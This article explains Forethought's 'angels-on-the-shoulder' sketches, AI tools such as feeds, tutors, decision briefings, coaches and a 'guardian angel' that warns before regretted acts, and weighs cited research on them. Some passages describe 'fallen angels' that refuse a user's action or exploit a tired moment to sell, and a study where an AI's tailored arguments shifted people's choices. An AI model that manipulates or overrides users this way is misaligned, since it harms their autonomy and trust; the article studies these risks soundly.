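# Forethought's "Angels-on-the-Shoulder": AI Tools for Better Personal Decisions

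## What Forethought proposed, and why

Angels-on-the-shoulder are AI tools that help people act as they would want to on reflection. The research group Forethought uses the name for five kinds of tool: a content feed, a tutor, a briefing service, a coach for self-reflection, and a "guardian angel" that warns someone who is about to do something they may regret. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob, Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar described all five in Forethought's *Design Sketches* on 29 January 2026. They imagined software that near-term AI could support, and acknowledged that ordinary chatbots already do some of this.

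### The authors and the series

Forethought is a research nonprofit in Oxford that studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than people. Private donors fund it, according to its *About us* page. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the group in mid-2024. They built it out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, as they explain in their announcement, *Forethought: a new AI macrostrategy group*.

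Rose Hadshar is the only one of the sketch's four authors on Forethought's team list. She managed projects at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then researched AI governance, according to her Forethought page. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose Forethought page describes him as a research consultant, worked at the same institute and has a doctorate in mathematics. Lizka Vaintrob spent about three years producing content for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Rethink Priorities, according to her Forethought page. Oliver Sourbut works at the Future of Life Foundation on ways to raise human collective intelligence. He previously modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to his MATS profile.

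A week after the sketch appeared, the same four people published an overview of the series it belongs to, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which sorts nineteen imagined technologies into five clusters. The angels-on-the-shoulder cluster is for individuals. The other four cover collective epistemics (how people and societies work out what is true and what to do), strategic awareness, coordination between groups, and ways to verify agreements without exposing private information.

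Forethought labels the angels sketch "a rough research note" and says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions. In the forum copy of the overview, also titled *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, the authors add that they have not ranked the ideas, that some probably "aren't great", and that they made the designs over-specific to be concrete. The angels sketch contains no trial of any tool. Its authors hoped to help readers picture the technology and to get builders started.

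### Five tools, one of which interrupts

- An aligned recommender system is a content feed that picks what the user will later be glad to have seen, where most current feeds pick what keeps people scrolling.
- A personalised learning system is an AI tutor that plans and adapts a course around one person's goals, gaps and routines.
- Deep briefing gives someone who faces a decision an AI-written summary of the facts, options and trade-offs.
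- Reflection scaffolding is an AI coach that asks questions to help a person examine their own thinking and values.
- A guardian angel runs all the time on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and warns them before an act they may regret.

Forethought says that some of these tools would behave more like "angels-in-the-pocket", which do nothing until someone calls on them. A briefing starts when the user requests one, and coaching starts with a conversation. The tutor is a borderline case, since in Forethought's design it may propose a course after detecting that its user keeps getting confused. Only the guardian angel monitors what a person is doing so that it can interrupt before they finish.

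Four of the five tools are not designed to spot bad reasoning as it happens, though the proposal's name could suggest that they are, as could the series overview, which describes the cluster as tools for better decisions "in real time". Even the guardian angel checks mainly for acts that are risky, wasteful, unkind or at odds with the user's stated values, and for signs of tiredness or hurry. An email can be logical and still be one that its writer will regret sending. The closest design in the series to an error detector is rhetoric highlighting, which flags persuasive but misleading sentences and which Forethought lists under collective epistemics.

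### Endorsed decisions and fallen angels

*Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools*, Forethought's short newsletter version, summarizes the expected benefit as "more endorsed decisions, and fewer unforced errors". An endorsed decision is one that the person still approves of after time and reflection. The authors don't formally define the term, but they apply this test throughout. A feed succeeds if its users are happy weeks later with what they viewed, and a guardian angel should put what the user would later endorse ahead of the impulse of the moment.

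Under this standard, people judge their own decisions later, when they are calmer. The outcome alone doesn't determine their judgment, since someone may still endorse a sensible risk that failed or disapprove of a reckless bet that won. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide what a good life is, but does have to rely on the user's later judgment, which a persuasive tool could itself influence.

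That possibility resembles what "Angels-on-the-Shoulder" calls "fallen angels", which are similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. The angels themselves should give information and help people make real choices. Both kinds of tool could use nearly all the same technology. Software that recognises when someone is tired and angry can suggest waiting until morning to send a message, but it could also refuse to send the message or use that moment to sell them something. One optional feature of the guardian angel is already close to the line between helping and constraining, because it may report a problem to an outside party whom the user trusts. Which of the two it does seems to depend on who chose the outside party and whether the user can switch the reporting off.

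### The case for better judgment

Forethought argues that people make worse decisions than they could, for three reasons. They know less than they might, because learning takes effort and attention is scarce. They miss what is going on around them, because gathering and combining facts about their own situation takes a lot of work. And they choose under pressure, in ways that do not reflect what they care about. Forethought thinks all three problems could be solved in principle. Cheap AI labour would help most directly with the first two. The coach and the guardian angel are meant to help with the third, since more facts do little for someone who is furious.

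Forethought says that many serious problems involve someone making a decision that looks obviously bad in retrospect, such as signing a contract without reading the fine print or adopting a policy without understanding how it might change incentives. These are unforced errors, which the person could have avoided with available information or a moment's thought.

The phrase "in retrospect" calls for some caution, because flaws in a decision look plainer once everyone knows how it turned out. Forethought doesn't estimate how many serious mistakes a briefing or a warning would have prevented. The contract is a fair example, since the fine print was there to read. The policy is a less clear one, because even experts with plenty of time can fail to predict how people will respond to new incentives.

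The last step concerns AI. The authors write that humanity is in a period when individual and collective decisions could shape the long-term future, and that the quality of those decisions depends partly on the tools available. The series overview compares the present course to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock to see what happens; a crew that survived would owe it to luck rather than wisdom. The authors acknowledge that the tools "aren't sufficient on their own", and that the challenges might prove insurmountable even in the more sensible world of the series title.

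### Why now

This much would justify building such tools at some point. The argument for building them early comes from two companion articles.

In *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, December 2025), Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut ask which large change AI will bring first and compare three possible paths. On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, the world stays much like today's until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. On the "turbocharged economy" path, growth, research and unemployment all surge before superintelligence arrives. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so that major unforced errors are "technically avoidable" by the time more powerful systems arrive.

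The authors doubt that planners should bet on the silent path, because existing systems already seem nearly capable enough to bring about important changes, technology seldom advances in large jumps, and people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. They also think the order is partly a choice, because funders and builders can speed up some technologies relative to others. They argue that later generations of researchers can work on later transitions with a great deal of automated help, but only people aware of the problem now can work on the earliest ones. They say they are more confident that the question is important than that their answers are right.

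In spring 2026, a reader commenting on *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, the LessWrong copy of the second companion article, raised an objection to the epistemics-first path. The reader observed that AI systems already think faster and more cheaply than people and know more than any one person, yet this had helped surprisingly little outside fields such as mathematics and coding. Training works best where feedback is quick and easy to get, which favours mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people over philosophy and long-range strategy. This is one person's impression, and another commenter expected general reasoning to improve. If it is right, persuasive AI will arrive before wise AI, and the early transformation could be a bad one.

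In Forethought's April 2026 article *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar say they think AI could make epistemics much better or much worse, because a change in either direction tends to reinforce itself. People with good information and reasoning tools can more easily tell which further tools are good, while people with bad ones find this harder, especially if somebody is working to mislead them. They cite the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of improvement, and cults that cut members off from doubting relatives as an example of decline.

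AI adds new feedback loops. Text that models produce becomes training data for later models, so errors can carry over, and the behaviour of early systems shapes what users expect and will pay for. AI could also weaken existing limits on distortion and deception. Sustaining a distorted picture of the world across a society used to take many willing people, but automated labour can do that work more cheaply. Societies have adapted to new methods of deception in the past, but they do so at human speed, which may be too slow to keep up with AI.

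Some outside evidence supports parts of this. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cite work by Shumailov and colleagues in which generative models degenerated after repeated training on their own output, gradually losing the rarer parts of the data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which feedback between people and language models, combined with too much trust, entrenches confident false beliefs across a population. It also reports that in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. The paper calls this partial support, which seems right because ideas can become less varied without becoming false. All of this evidence concerns the downward spiral. The historical examples are the only evidence for the upward one, and Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar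 suspect that the downward spiral may be stronger.

### From better personal decisions to a better society

Even if the tools help people make more decisions they endorse, society may not benefit. "Angels-on-the-Shoulder" concedes this, saying, "People can make endorsed decisions that are bad for the world!" A fraudster with an excellent briefing tool, for example, would become more effective and might never regret it. Forethought's only response is that it is inclined to think the world is generally better when people decide better by their own standards. That is plausible where people mostly want to cooperate or leave one another alone, but less so where one person's gain is another's loss.

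A less obvious objection applies even when nobody has bad intentions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe an economic model in which good personal advice can destroy the shared knowledge it depends on. The model separates general knowledge from knowledge of one's own case. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, whose general knowledge covers how stocks differ from treasury bonds and whose personal knowledge covers their own tolerance for risk and other income. People usually learn both at once, and as they learn they add a little to what everyone knows. An AI adviser that supplies the personal knowledge removes much of the reason to make the effort to learn, and those small contributions to shared knowledge are lost too.

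Kallel and El Louadi reduce the mechanism to one line:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

Here G is the stock of general knowledge now, G′ is the stock in the next period, δ is the share that decays each period, e is average human effort, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. The stock settles where decay equals replenishment, at G = λe/δ, so a lasting 25% fall in effort eventually shrinks the stock by 25%. The stock may then fall further, because personal facts are worth less to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret them. A smaller stock therefore lowers the return on effort again, and past a certain point the decline becomes self-reinforcing.

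Collapse would require people to cut their effort sharply as AI advice improves, and nobody has yet measured how sharply they do. Kallel and El Louadi report a suggestive finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But the programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis, or spent the time they saved on harder problems that also add to public knowledge.

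The danger seems to differ among the angels. A briefing that replaces research closely matches the worrying case in the model, but a tutor or a questioning coach does not match it well because the user still has to make an effort. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better pooling of human-generated knowledge always raises welfare in their model. That finding is closer to the aims of Forethought's collective epistemics cluster than to anything an angel does for one person.

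Another concern is who gets help first. In a forum discussion of the December article, a reader worried that an authoritarian government with early access to superior strategic insight could use it to entrench itself without misinforming anybody. Lizka Vaintrob replied that she shared the concern, and that differences in access and adoption matter as well as the design of the tools. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden expect that whoever devotes enough computing power will be able to build strong tools of this kind quickly.

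The authors leave open whether a good future depends more on raising the floor, by improving everyone's epistemics, or on raising the ceiling, by improving the clearest thinking. The answer affects what to build and for whom. A cheap feed for millions of people raises the floor. A briefing system for a few officials might do more for the decisions about AI that worry Forethought most, if the officials use it. They may have little reason to. One reader of *Some angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools*, the sketch's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that most professional settings reward careful reasoning poorly. The authors similarly worry that the people who would gain most from reflection scaffolding may be the least likely to adopt it, and they single out important decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories.

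## Tools for feeds, learning, briefing and reflection

Forethought thinks current models could already manage most of the individual steps in its feed, tutor, briefing service and coach. It is less sure they could do so reliably enough, and the problem grows with the number of steps. If ten steps must all go right and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole system works about 60% of the time.

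### A feed that people are glad of later

An aligned recommender system begins by collecting candidates, such as posts from people the user follows, articles they saved for later and whatever is trending. It can pay for access on the user's behalf. It rates each item on its content and on other people's reviews, then ranks the items using a model of what this user values. Forethought wants that model to draw on several signals, so that no single one dominates:

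- ratings that the user gives a few days later
- what the user is naturally drawn to
- which items led on to other worthwhile things, and which led to things that felt empty
- times when the user would have preferred to work, nap or go for a walk
- requests made on the spot, for something light or for a challenge
- occasional longer interviews about what the user wants from their reading

Suppose someone clicks on every story about a celebrity trial and, three days later, rates most of them a waste of time. A feed built on clicks would show more of the trial, while one built only on the later ratings might fill up with serious essays that the user never opens. A feed that combines clicks and ratings should still be enjoyable and should sometimes suggest putting the phone down.

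The later ratings are the hardest data to collect. Few people want to review what they read days ago, and Forethought suspects that many would struggle to say which pieces had been useful. A good system needs a lot of this data, but people have little reason to supply it until the system is good. Forethought suggests occasionally interviewing users in depth and using their answers to train a model that predicts later approval from plentiful data such as clicks. It also suggests starting with people who dislike their current feeds enough to put up with clumsy questions. But those people may want unusual things from a feed, so a model trained on them could work badly for everyone else.

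The other obstacle is that platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, and they reward creators who keep people there. One way around this is an add-on that filters what existing platforms recommend. It would have plenty of content to work with, but the platforms may try to block it because it would cost them advertising revenue. The alternative is a new platform, which wouldn't need anyone's permission but would have to find its own content and audience.

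Forethought expects users to prefer the better feed, "at least on reflection", and thinks large platforms would change if they began to lose their audience to it. But people often open a feed when they are tired and not reflecting. A fair trial would randomly assign people to one of the two feeds and ask them weeks later what they were glad to have seen. It would also count how many had gone back to the old feed, because surveying only those who stayed would make the new one look better than it is.

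### A tutor that plans the course

The personalised learning system is for people who already know what they want to learn. For example, a nurse moving into hospital management might have two months to learn to read a budget. The system agrees the purpose and deadline with her, maps the subject and works out what she needs to know first. If it can't tell from her work what she already knows, it tests her. Then it writes a curriculum, adapting the best existing material and adding exercises where she is confused.

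After that, the system fits lessons into her day. It may prompt her at a regular hour, offer a short exercise when she seems to have attention to spare, or place something relevant in her news feed. It revises the plan as she progresses. A course can also run indefinitely, with AI agents checking for new developments in a field she wants to follow.

Forethought calls this a fairly intense technical project. The tutor has to observe its user across her digital environment to learn about her work and habits, and early mistakes affect the rest of the course. If the tutor wrongly judges at the start that the nurse understands depreciation, later lessons will build on something she doesn't know. Simpler products could each handle one stage. A developer might make a fixed course interactive, or build a database of what good teaching resources cover and whom they suit, which many tutors could share.

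In the sketch, learning is also meant to feel "effortless", so the user's own impression is a poor guide to whether it worked. A course may feel easy because the tutor explains things well and picks the right next step, or because it supplies most of the answers. Asking the nurse to work on an unfamiliar budget without AI would distinguish the two cases. A trial of the tutor would need to give the same kind of test to its users and to a comparison group who studied for as long by other means.

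### A briefing on a job offer

Deep briefing is meant to do in minutes what would take a team of analysts days. Suppose the user has a job offer in another city. The system first asks what the decision is and what matters to them. It then searches their email and other files for context, where it might find the offer letter, the notice period on their lease and messages about a parent's health. It also does some preliminary research on the employer and the city.

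Next it looks at what tends to happen to people who make similar moves. It considers who else has a stake, such as a partner who would have to change jobs, and how much say each person has. It also generates options the user may not have thought of, like asking to work remotely for six months, and looks for their weak points. If an important fact is missing, it finds the fact or adds "find out first" to the options.

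The user receives a short brief with the best options, the trade-offs between them and a confidence level for each main point. They can expand any part or rerun the analysis with a different assumption, such as a higher rent. The user still makes the decision. Forethought thinks that handing over decisions entirely could gradually disempower humanity if taken too far.

Forethought expects two main difficulties. The first is context ingestion, which means collecting the messages, documents and other data a tool needs to understand a situation. Much of what matters to a decision may never have been written down. The second is reliable analysis, because language models give standard advice well in standard situations but do worse when the answer depends on details. For a first product, Forethought suggests consumer decisions such as finding a place to live or choosing a second-hand car, where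 many people face similar choices but no single answer suits them all.

### How well models weigh options

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models weigh competing options when no answer key exists, using AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. Fable 5, the best model, picked the proposal the experts preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

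With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That would matter for a briefing tool, which is supposed to do research before it compares anything.

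Models do much better when they can try something and look at the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Someone weighing a job offer can't take the job several times and compare the outcomes, so their case looks more like the proposals in TASTE.

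Neither test involves personal decisions. A brief doesn't have to pick the winner, but it does have to get its components right. That is closer to ordinary office work, where the evidence is also discouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. For now, a deep briefing seems most useful for finding facts and options that the user can check, and least trustworthy when it ranks them.

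Another problem is that private context about a user can make a tool more persuasive. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI assigned a ranking to argue for, and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's background and values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% otherwise, although the recommendation and the evidence were the same. Participants felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as detectably more correct or trustworthy. Adapting only its manner of speaking to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings. A brief that draws on information about the ill parent could therefore tilt the decision through what it emphasizes, even if every fact in it is true. Presenting the trade-offs in several ways, as Forethought proposes,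 might help to counter this.

### When other advisers expect the user to ask an AI

Someone with a job offer may also ask a human adviser, and the adviser may guess that an AI will give a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model what the adviser should do about it. The client wants to estimate a number, such as the salary they would need in the new city. They start with a guess m, hear the adviser's figure A and, with probability p, also consult an AI that gives the figure P. They then average what they have, weighting each figure by how much they trust it:

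Without the AI: D = (m + aA) / (1 + a)

With the AI: D = (m + aA + bP) / (1 + a + b)

Here D is the client's final estimate, and a and b are the client's trust in the adviser and the AI, measured against their trust in their own guess. The adviser wants D to land as near as possible to a target T, and has to choose A before knowing whether the client will consult the AI. Minimising the expected squared error gives

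A = T + (T − m)/a + Δ(T − P)

The second term corrects for the client's own guess. The third offsets the AI by pushing the adviser's figure away from the AI's. Its strength is

Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p], where t = b/(1 + a)

Suppose the adviser correctly believes that the client needs £60,000, the client also guesses £60,000, and the AI says £50,000. The client trusts all three figures equally (a = b = 1 and t = ½) and has an even chance of consulting the AI. Then Δ is about 0.31, and the adviser says roughly £63,100. A client who consults the AI ends up at about £57,700, which is closer to the truth than the £56,700 they would have reached if the adviser had said £60,000. A client who doesn't consult it ends up at about £61,500 instead of exactly £60,000. So even an adviser who cares only about the truth has a reason to exaggerate, which makes the estimates of clients who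 rely on that adviser alone less accurate.

The offset grows as consultation becomes more likely. It is largest when trust in the AI is moderate, because the adviser doesn't need to correct an AI that nobody trusts and can't correct one that dominates the decision. The adviser's remaining error disappears when they know for certain whether the client will consult the AI. Telling an honest adviser about the AI should therefore help the client, but telling an adviser who is aiming for a sale would help them make it.

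The model assumes that the adviser can predict what the AI will recommend, perhaps by asking it the same question. A recommendation based on private email would be harder to predict, and Liu and Sinchaisri show that any unpredictable part of the recommendation adds error that the adviser can't remove. The clients in their model also never suspect that advice is slanted. A briefing tool that read the adviser's letter would make the same mistake if it counted £63,100 as an independent estimate.

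The two researchers also ran an online forecasting game with 69 people on a university course. When participants received advice from two supposed AI systems, they gave about 35% of the weight to their own first forecast, 37% to an "enterprise AI" and 28% to a "personal AI". The researchers then set the enterprise AI's forecast to offset the personal AI's error. The average final error fell from 30.3 to 24.9 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Because the researchers wrote the slanted advice, the game can't show whether human advisers would slant their advice in this way.

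### A coach that asks questions

Reflection scaffolding is for decisions that more information may not settle. A user considering a job offer, for example, might want the job mainly because a parent would be proud, or might be putting off a conversation with their partner.

The coach draws on journals, voice notes, the calendar and, if the user agrees, video, which it searches for signs of emotion. From these it builds a psychological profile of facts and hypotheses about the user, which it encrypts and stores on the user's device. The user and the coach agree on what kind of support the user wants. The user does most of the talking. The coach does most of its reasoning out of view and occasionally asks a question, repeats something the user said or challenges a claim that seems wrong. It might ask whether the user would still want a job if nobody else ever learned of it. Afterwards it can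 propose a small experiment, such as a week in a new city, and a date to talk again.

Forethought doesn't intend the coach for people in a mental health crisis. A separate module should recognise a crisis and refer the person to expert help. If the module is set to miss fewer people who need a doctor, and so would otherwise go on being coached, it will also send away more people who are merely sad.

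The largest relevant trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), tested something simpler, a 20-minute chat with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for the UK AI Security Institute. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the chat. Eight versions gave personal advice and differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether the advice was concrete, and whether the model had the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about their hobbies.

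Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also gave the control group suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% said they had followed them. Discussing a personal problem therefore added about 16 percentage points. Giving the model personal details raised the figure within the advice groups from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice. All of these figures are self-reported.

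The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the chat, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the control group, which had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Personal details raised scores a little, but only to the control group's level. People who followed advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to act on advice and to improve.

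One short chat with an older model can show that ordinary people act on a chatbot's advice, even about serious matters. It is much weaker evidence about a coach that asks questions and gets to know someone over months, and a newer model might also give better advice. The trial also measured how people felt, not whether they thought they had decided well. Someone who ends an engagement after careful thought may feel worse three weeks later and still be sure that they decided well.

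The safety results are harder to dismiss. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and the researchers filtered these out before participants could read them. Without the filter, 22 people, about 1% of the sample, would have received at least one in a single chat. If that risk stayed the same from chat to chat, someone who talked to the model every week for a year would have roughly a 40% chance of receiving one. Newer models may do better, but a coach that people use for years needs a much lower error rate than a chatbot they consult once.

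### Dedicated tools or ordinary chatbots

Many people already use chatbots to learn, get advice and think through decisions. Forethought suggests that a dedicated tool might do better through an interface suited to the task, training on the methods of expert coaches and analysts, easier access to context, and evaluation based on what users think after careful reflection.

Specialist products may not keep their advantage over general chatbots in knowing the user's context. Rahman and colleagues note that since June 2026 ChatGPT has let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to personalise its answers. Companies that make general chatbots have the same commercial reasons as specialist developers to give their products access to users' mail and calendars.

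Expert training could remain an advantage for longer, because good examples are hard to collect. In TASTE, researchers at first agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Discussing their preferences and keeping only those held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Coaches judging when to challenge a client might disagree just as often, so a company would need to pay for discussion as well as labels.

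Small inconveniences also affect whether people use these tools. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They tried in 53.6% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 42.4% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice. The tasks changed along with the codes, so code length may not explain the whole drop. The drop still fits Forethought's advice to build these tools into programs people already use. Building them in also helps the companies that own those programs.

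The best reason to build a separate tool seems to be that its effects could be evaluated later, not just at the end of a session. In the UK trial, hobby conversations did better than personal advice on mood straight after the chat, but three weeks later neither had an advantage. A product designed to please people by the end of a session could repeatedly favour conversations that have no lasting advantage.

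Forethought accepts that dedicated tools may be no better than chatbots. In that case it would try to influence the companies that make the chatbots, and it hopes competition from specialist products would push them in the same direction. Those companies could start by asking users, some weeks after a conversation, what they did and whether they are glad they did it. Luettgau and colleagues got about 95% of their participants to answer follow-up questions like these, but they recruited through Prolific, a platform for research volunteers, and ordinary users would probably be harder to reach.

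## Guardian angels: warnings before a regretted act

The guardian angel is the only one of the five tools that must judge a situation before its user asks for help. The philosophers Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed something similar in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*. Their AI would monitor the physical and environmental factors affecting a person's moral decisions, alert them to their biases and advise them on what to do. Because people disagree about what is right, the AI would work from the user's own values. Savulescu and Maslen argued that the AI would increase users' autonomy by helping them overcome natural psychological limits.

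Some of these warnings need very little intelligence. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that an alert saying that tiredness may be impairing someone's moral reasoning doesn't require a superhuman adviser. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, argued that this approach wasn't robust enough to guide behaviour, and preferred software that would try to persuade people with moral arguments, such as Kantian or utilitarian ones. Forethought's version covers money, reputation and the law as well as morality. It relies mostly on short prompts, so whether Klincewicz's objection applies depends on whether a short prompt changes what people do.

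### One angry email

Suppose a project manager learns at the end of a long day that a colleague has blamed her team for a missed deadline. She writes a reply calling him a liar and copies in the head of department.

The first step is context ingestion. Forethought would give the guardian angel access to her recent typing, chats and document edits, the recipients and her relationships with them, her calendar, and her earlier commitments. From these it could tell that she has to work with this colleague for another three months, that she has been in meetings since eight, and that she once asked for help to stop arguing by email.

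Two groups of detectors then run. One checks for common ethical, reputational, legal, financial, interpersonal, privacy and security pitfalls. The other checks for a hot state, meaning tiredness, hurry or strong emotion that makes a poor decision more likely. It helps to have both because a harsh email she wrote calmly after a night's sleep may be what she wants to send.

The response depends on how serious the problem looks:

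- no response at all
- a subtle visual cue, which she can expand if she wants to know more
- a gentle question, such as what she hopes her colleague will do after reading the email
- an explicit warning with a detailed analysis
- an alert to a trusted third party, if she has chosen that option

The guardian angel also offers alternatives that take one click. She can have the email rewritten in a calmer tone, delay it until morning, ask someone else to read it, add a safeguard or record her reasons for sending it. If none of these does what she wants, she can talk the problem through with the model, much as she would with the reflection coach. She can also send the email as it is.

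Forethought thinks no part of this is obviously out of reach, but expects the full version to be a major software project and perhaps expensive to run. It suggests starting with a "heated-email guard", a plugin for Gmail or Outlook. Finance firms that want to avoid expensive mistaken trades are another possible first market. A team could also build an assistant for itself and give it the organisation's handbook and the team's reviews of past projects.

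### Why reliability decides the matter

Forethought expects that users won't tolerate a guardian angel until it is highly reliable, which is a demanding standard. Suppose someone sends 1,000 messages and would regret 10 of them, and the detector catches 9 of those 10.

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms among the other 990 messages | about 50 | about 5 |
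| Share of warnings that are right | about 15% | about 65% |

In general, if r is the share of messages that the user would regret, h the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are right = rh / [rh + f(1 − r)]

Because regretted messages are rare (r is small), the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the hit rate h. If a detector caught all 10 regretted messages but kept the 5% false-alarm rate, only about 17% of its warnings would be correct. For someone who sends 40 messages a day, a 5% rate means about two false alarms every working day, while a 0.5% rate means about one a week.

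Developers can usually reduce false alarms by flagging only the most blatant cases, but the tool then misses more of the less obvious ones. The graded response eases this trade-off. A faint underline takes the user only a glance to check, so it can appear on weak evidence. An alert to a third party needs much stronger evidence, because at the 5% false-alarm rate about 50 of every 59 alerts would concern harmless messages.

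### What people do when software asks them to reconsider

The largest test of such a warning took place on Twitter. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, wanted to interrupt people posting in the heat of the moment. They cite earlier research in which Facebook users commonly regretted negative or offensive comments, often explaining that they had been venting frustration or were highly emotional when they posted.

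Over six weeks in 2021, three researchers randomly assigned 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply in English to see either a prompt before posting or no prompt. The prompt showed users their reply and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day. Two of the researchers worked at Twitter.

Users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies overall, with no significant change in their total number of replies. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, which is a small sign that users learned some restraint from the warnings rather than relying on them in its place. The overall effect was modest, probably in part because prompts were rare. Prompted users saw about two each on average, while users in the other group sent about six offensive replies each.

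So a short prompt can change behaviour, although most people ignore it. The effect also wore off. Users were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and with each further prompt they became more likely to send the reply as written. This happened even though the prompts were accurate by one measure. In a check Katsaros and colleagues ran before the experiment, outside reviewers judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies toxic. Someone who keeps seeing mistaken warnings would presumably stop paying attention even sooner.

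People may not regret sending a toxic reply, and the experiment measured regret only crudely, by counting the tweets users deleted after posting them. Katsaros and colleagues predicted that prompted users would delete fewer, but users in both groups deleted about 18 each. The prompts may still have prevented some regret. They changed or stopped only about 0.6 replies per user, so the experiment could easily have missed the difference even if users would otherwise have deleted every one of those replies.

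Advice on tone also leads people to change their messages, but it can make the messages worse. *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,532 people in the UK imagined negotiating with a shop over a bicycle repair. Each wrote a one-sentence message, and an assistant then advised them to sound either friendlier or more assertive. When AI had adapted the advice to the message, 50% to 64% chose to change their message, depending on the experiment and on whether the assistant also highlighted a word. When the advice did not depend on the message's existing tone, 36% did so in one experiment and 40% in the other.

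In a third experiment, 408 people read the messages from the shop's side. They formed a better impression of the customer when the message had been made friendlier. The assistant had also confidently told writers that sounding assertive would improve their chances of a good offer, and many followed that advice, but readers were less willing to make concessions after reading messages revised to sound assertive. On a nine-point scale, their willingness fell from 5.2 to 4.7 for messages revised with the AI's advice, and from 5.2 to 4.2 for those revised with the other advice.

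Nobody in these experiments was really angry or had to live with the result, and the assistant commented on every message. So the experiments can't show how people would react to an occasional warning about a real quarrel. But they show that a guardian angel's suggested rewrite needs testing as much as its warning does, ideally on the people who receive the message.

### Help that nobody asked for

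A correct warning may not help if it comes at a bad moment. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested PEARL, an AI helper for players of a game. Four of the ten participants disliked its unprompted interruptions. They seldom objected to the content, and several of them liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it. One complained of getting comments on every change before finishing them all. The paper compares these interruptions to those of Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in old versions of Microsoft Office.

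Other users have been more forgiving. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that follows a practical task from the user's point of view and gives instructions for each step. Nearly all of the 20 participants rated its timing as acceptable or better. Three noticed mid-step interruptions, including one who was still scooping peanut butter when the system announced that the step was finished, but they found these acceptable, mainly because they were early reminders rather than irrelevant advice. One participant who already knew the task was less patient about waiting for instructions. A guardian angel would often interrupt experienced people doing something familiar, so its users may be less tolerant.

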